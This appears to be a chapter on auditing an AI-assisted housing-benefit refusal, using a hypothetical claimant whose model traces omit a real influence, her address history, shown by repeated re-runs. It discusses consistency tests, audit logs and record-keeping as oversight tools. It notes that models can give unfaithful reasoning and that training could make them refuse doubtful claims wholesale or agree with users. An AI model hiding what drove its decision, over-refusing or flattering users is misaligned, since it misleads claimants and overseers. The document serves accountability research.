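Ms Doyle can't tell from the trace whether her addresses influenced the result. But her council still has the model, the prompt and her form, so it can re-run the decision by giving the model the same form again, or a copy with one fact changed, to see how the outcome varies.

### One file, two hundred runs

Suppose again that she is over the limit only on the higher reading of the ambiguous pension figure. An engineer runs the original file 100 times, and the model recommends refusal in 90 of them. The engineer then deletes her three earlier addresses, which do not affect entitlement, and runs the edited file 100 times. The model recommends refusal in 30 of those runs. None of the first 100 traces includes any reference to her having moved.

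Chance does not plausibly explain a gap of 60 percentage points, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 49 to 71. The addresses therefore influence what the system does with this file, but its traces omit that influence. Reading more traces would hardly help, because if her moves appeared in even 4 per cent of them, they would almost certainly have appeared at least once in 100.

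The traces are still informative as a group. If 90 of the first hundred use the higher pension figure and only 30 of the second hundred do, the engineer has learned that the addresses affect the decision by changing how the model reads an ambiguous entry. *Thought Branches* (2025) argues more generally that a single trace is not enough to interpret a reasoning model and that researchers should study the range of traces a prompt can produce.

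Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, ran a similar test on 65 requests under nine real policies, including Airbnb's refund rules and the US tax authority's rules on waiving penalties. They chose requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had sometimes approved and sometimes denied, and showed the model three near-identical past cases with each one. Changing only the recorded outcomes of those cases from denial to approval raised the approval rate by 39.1 percentage points. In one request, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. The model refused all six times when the past cases were recorded as denials and approved all six times when they were recorded as approvals. The researchers quote the model's reason for one of these approvals, which cites the rule on amenities that do not function but does not cite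 the past cases.

That reason was a single sentence in the answer, and the model's reasoning was switched off, so the sentence is more like a refusal letter than a trace. In a related experiment with invented policies, switching reasoning on reduced the effect from 55.1 to 37.5 points.

### The refusal under appeal

Ms Doyle's refusal came from one run on 3 March. Nobody can observe what that run would have produced without her earlier addresses, but the totals from repeated runs limit the possibilities. Without the addresses, 70 runs in 100 end in an award, compared with 10 in 100 when they are included. At most 10 of the 70 awards would still have been awards with the addresses, so between 60 and 70 would have been refusals. Therefore, 60 to 70 of the 90 refusals, or 67 to 78 per cent, depended on the addresses. These limits are approximate because each version was run only 100 times.

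English civil courts decide disputed facts on the balance of probabilities, so 67 per cent could be enough if there were no evidence to the contrary. A smaller effect might not be enough. If deleting the addresses reduced refusals only from 90 to 80, the same reasoning would give an 11 to 22 per cent chance that her refusal depended on them, though a council deciding thousands of claims would still be wronging many people. Two hundred runs would barely distinguish a gap of that size from chance, and would usually miss effects as small as those in the loan study.

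There may be no exact answer for a single run, because the model selects tokens partly at random and there is more than one way to hold those random choices fixed while the prompt changes. A court might do better to ask whether the addresses substantially raised the chance of refusal, which the test shows directly.

The runs also don't test the official's own decision, which nobody can re-run. If she had read the form herself and settled on the higher pension figure, the addresses might have influenced the recommendation without affecting her decision.

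### What can spoil the test

Re-running a decision only a few times can give a misleading result. Yao and colleagues selected borderline requests by collecting four decisions on each and keeping those with an approval rate between 25 and 75 per cent. When they ran the 65 selected requests another 34 times each, 41 fell outside that range. A council that re-ran a file four times and got four refusals would know little about how often the model would refuse it.

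The test also needs the original model, because a successor may behave differently. The recorded outcomes of past cases clearly affected Claude Haiku 5.5 but had no detectable effect on Claude Opus 5.5, a larger model in the same family. Yao and colleagues advise repeating the test whenever the model changes. If the March model no longer exists, a test on its replacement is not direct evidence of how the March model behaved.

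Changes to the prompt cause the same difficulty. When the researchers added a sentence telling DeepSeek not to rely on recorded decisions, the effect fell from 39.0 to 29.1 points. If a council had added a similar warning about addresses since March, it could run the test honestly and get a reassuring result that did not apply to Ms Doyle's refusal.

Even with the right model and prompt, an engineer may change more than intended. A form with no address history might look incomplete, which could itself affect the result. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* tested each attribute in two ways, by removing it and by setting it to the same level for both options. Here, the engineer could compare deleting the earlier addresses with replacing the history with one long tenancy. If both reduce refusals by about the same amount, the missing field does not explain the drop.

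Posner and Saran note that small changes in wording can shift a model's output, so they could not be sure whether their prompt variations worked because of what they meant. An engineer can allow for this by also testing a change that should not matter, such as a different telephone number. If the new number reduced refusals from 90 to 60, the result for the addresses would be much weaker evidence.

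A deeper objection, which *Silicon Formalism* (2026) attributes to Gui and Toubia, is that when an experimenter changes one fact, the model may assume that others have changed too. *Silicon Formalism* followed their advice to tell the model that it was in an experiment and to make the question explicitly causal, and the results of its legal experiment did not change. This remedy suits research better than an appeal, because a prompt that announces an experiment is no longer the prompt that produced the refusal. The objection matters less to Ms Doyle, because if her address history led the model to assume that she was careless, that assumption is part of the influence she is complaining about.

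### Testing the reasons that a trace gives

Deleting a field tests for an influence that the trace leaves out. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a consistency test that starts from what the trace includes. It has four steps:

1. Give the model a prompt *p*, and record its trace *c* and answer *a*.
2. Identify the factors that *c* presents as decisive.
3. Write a new prompt *p′* in which those factors are different, and record the new answer *a′*.
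4. Score the trace 0 if its reasoning explains how *a* and *a′* compare, and −1 if it does not.

According to Ms Doyle's trace, her income was decisive. If the engineer replaces the ambiguous pension figure with one clearly below the limit, the model should recommend an award. If it still recommends refusal, something other than her income probably led to the result. The table adds two invented results to the earlier ones.

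| Version of the file | Refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 90 |
| Earlier addresses deleted | 30 |
| Lower pension figure made explicit, addresses kept | 4 |
| Higher pension figure made explicit, earlier addresses deleted | 99 |

The trace passes the consistency test, because changing her income reverses the outcome in nearly every run. It is still unfaithful, as the runs without the earlier addresses show, so a council that reported only the consistency test would mislead people even though the result was accurate. However, the last row shows that if the higher figure is correct, the model would almost always have refused her wherever she had lived, and a court might refuse a remedy for that reason.

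A faithful trace can also fail this check. If Ms Doyle's savings disqualified her too, lowering her pension would not reverse the refusal, even though her income was one of the grounds. Someone must also judge whether the trace "explains" the two answers. Pres and colleagues suggest using language models for this, but models that judged traces in hint tests disagreed widely about what counted as acknowledging a cue.

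Pres and colleagues mainly want developers to train models to pass such tests. It is harder for a model to score well through attractive wording in this training than when only the trace is rewarded, because the score also depends on what the model does when the facts change. They accept that a model might lose some accuracy, and that it might learn to avoid contradiction by giving overcautious answers. In benefit cases, for example, a model could be very consistent by refusing every doubtful claim for the same stated reason. Pres and colleagues also cite evidence that consistency training can increase a model's tendency to agree with its user.

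### What the council has to keep

None of these tests is possible unless the council has kept what it needs to repeat the decision:

- the model itself, or at least its exact version if a supplier runs it;
- the whole prompt, including the rules digest and any records or past cases that the system retrieved;
- the settings that control randomness and the amount of reasoning;
- the raw trace and the answer from every run on the file, including runs the council did not use;
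- what the official had on screen, and what she did with it.

Brandes calls such a record "sufficient" if it has both adequacy and fidelity. Adequacy means that a reader can use the record to explain the decision, see its limits, work it out again and challenge it. Fidelity means that what the record reports is true. A sufficient record can still document a decision that was wrong on the merits. Brandes treats conformance separately, as whether the record has the required fields and they agree with one another. General software checks can settle only conformance.

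Two of Brandes's invented records show why the distinction matters. In one, annotators had disagreed about how to label an item, and Brandes rewrote the record to make them appear unanimous. This was the false record that passed every automated check, and only a comparison with the annotation platform's own log, which the person deciding had not written, would have exposed it. The other record was truthful and also passed every check, but the system had misapplied its rule by treating a change made before a clinical trial began as if it came afterwards. A reader could find that mistake by applying the rule to the dates in the record.

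An arithmetic error in Ms Doyle's trace would be like the misapplied rule, because she could find it herself. The influence of her addresses is more like the falsified record, because the evidence has to come from outside the text, although nobody at the council falsified anything. Re-running the decision provides some of that evidence. Brandes wrote both the records and the checks, so the study can't show how often real records are false.

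Brandes also thinks a record should state whether anyone can re-run the decision and which parts, such as a reviewer's judgment, cannot be repeated. None of the 25 platform statements in the study did so.

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a running log of model versions, prompt templates, settings, approvals and later changes. Each entry carries a hash, a short code that software calculates from the entry and the previous entry's hash. If someone alters an entry, the hashes no longer match. A council that controlled the whole log could recalculate every hash, so stronger versions of the design add signatures or register the hashes with an outside timestamping service. The researchers built a small working version and acknowledge that a log can show what happened and in what order, but not what caused it.

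For privacy, they prefer logs that hold hashes and redacted summaries instead of full text, which creates a difficulty for appeals. A hash can prove that a copy of Ms Doyle's prompt is genuine, but nobody can reconstruct the prompt from it. The council would need to keep the full text separately, under tighter access controls, at least until the appeal deadline has passed.

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) propose that organisations keep records from four stages: commissioning the system, building the model, making decisions and investigating them afterwards. A trace comes from only one of these stages, and on this approach the reasons for choosing the model and the results of earlier tests matter as much. The records should be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible, which rules out simply storing everything.

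Caputo would give records of this kind legal force in the United States. An agency that relied on an AI system would add a "Model and System Dossier" to the administrative record. It would cover the system's role, data, test results for different groups, monitoring, known weaknesses in its explanations, suppliers' restrictions and a log of changes. The agency would have to update the Dossier and give notice if a change significantly altered outcomes, reasoning or the people affected. Caputo also wants agencies to check whether the cause given in a model's explanation of a decision fits the system's behaviour in similar cases, which is close to the consistency test.

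In return, courts would presume that the technical side of a properly audited decision was reasonable. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw. The results for Ms Doyle's file would show such a flaw, but she would need access to the model to obtain them, and a change log does not preserve the old model. The presumption would be fairer if the agency had to keep each version usable until the appeals against its decisions were over.

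### Letting an explicit model decide

These checks are needed because the language model makes the decision and nobody can inspect how. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, proposes having a Bayesian network make the decision instead. Experts would build the network, a diagram of conditions linked by probabilities, from the statutory rules. The language model would only read the documents and suggest a value for each condition, and the network would work out whether the applicant was eligible.

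In Leonelli's example, an applicant seems to be unemployed, but the file also contains weak signs of regular income. The network treats this combination as inconsistent and has the language model reread the bank statements and employers' letters, where it finds no regular income. The network then gives a probability of 0.83 that the applicant has no income, 0.88 that the contribution record is long enough and 0.87 that the applicant is eligible. A refused applicant could dispute one condition, such as the contribution record, and know that the calculation had used it.

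A network for housing benefit would not include how often someone has moved. That would not fully protect Ms Doyle, because a language model would still read the form under this design, and her addresses affected how the language model read an ambiguous pension entry. The council could reduce the risk by giving the model only the page about pensions. Leonelli considers the step from documents to conditions unsolved, and warns that a well-built network can produce systematically wrong results if the language model misses relevant passages.

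Relying on experts is also slow and expensive, and experts disagree. A network that learned its structure from past decisions could reproduce past practice instead of following the statute. Someone with the authority to revise the network must do so whenever the law changes. If the structure is wrong, the output will still look orderly and may carry more authority than a language model's answer would. The data behind Idaho's care-budget formula had a similar fault. Leonelli's scheme is also still a design that nobody has tested on real claims.

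A Bayesian network seems excessive for a benefit with a fixed income limit. An ordinary program can add two pensions and compare the total with the limit, and an official can resolve the ambiguous entry by asking for a pension statement. The network would be more useful where several pieces of uncertain evidence bear on one condition. It would help least with judgments such as an asylum seeker's credibility, which are hard to break down into conditions in advance.

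### Who would run the tests

Computing time is probably the smallest expense, since a council with its own model could run a short file 200 times fairly cheaply. Hiring an independent expert to design the test and interpret the results would cost far more, perhaps more than the benefit in dispute. Even with free help, Ms Doyle could not run the test herself, because the council holds the model and the prompt.

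The council could run the test for Ms Doyle, but it would have an interest in the result. It could choose the fields least likely to matter, stop when the results favoured it, or leave out runs that didn't. Yao and colleagues fixed their measures and statistical tests before the main runs, and an appeal could do the same. Ms Doyle's adviser would name the facts to change, the two sides would agree on the number of runs, and the council would hand over every result. It is less clear that a tribunal could order this, because her right to relevant documents covers what the council already holds, and these results would not exist until someone ran the test.

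Choosing the facts is difficult too. An engineer who tests 20 irrelevant fields at the usual statistical threshold should expect about one false alarm. Intuition is also a poor guide to what a model will do. Yao and colleagues showed models past cases with the recorded outcomes removed. All six Claude and GPT models were less likely to approve a new request after seeing cases that deserved approval than after seeing cases that deserved refusal.

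For these reasons, most testing should happen before anyone appeals. A public body could vary common details such as nationality, postcode and number of moves across a large sample of old files, then publish the results for each version of its model. It would pay for the testing once, and every claimant could use the results. Caputo suggests three kinds of auditor for American agencies: units inside each agency, outside bodies such as the Government Accountability Office and inspectors general, and a central reviewer for the highest-impact systems. Internal units may share the blind spots of the people they check, and the outside bodies would need more money and technical staff. If a supplier claims secrecy, a court could let the challenger's expert examine the system under a confidentiality order, but the challenger would still need an expert.

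Cobbe and colleagues warn against leaving oversight to the people affected by decisions, and the expense of these tests strengthens that warning. A workable rule might require any body that relies on a trace to pay for the tests that support it. A small council might find this burdensome, which is a reason to share the testing with other councils that use the same model and prompt.

In many merits appeals, including Ms Doyle's, re-running the decision would waste money, because a letter from the pension provider would show which figure is right. Re-running is worth the expense mainly in judicial review and discrimination claims, where the dispute is about what influenced the decision, and where the same fault may have affected many other people.
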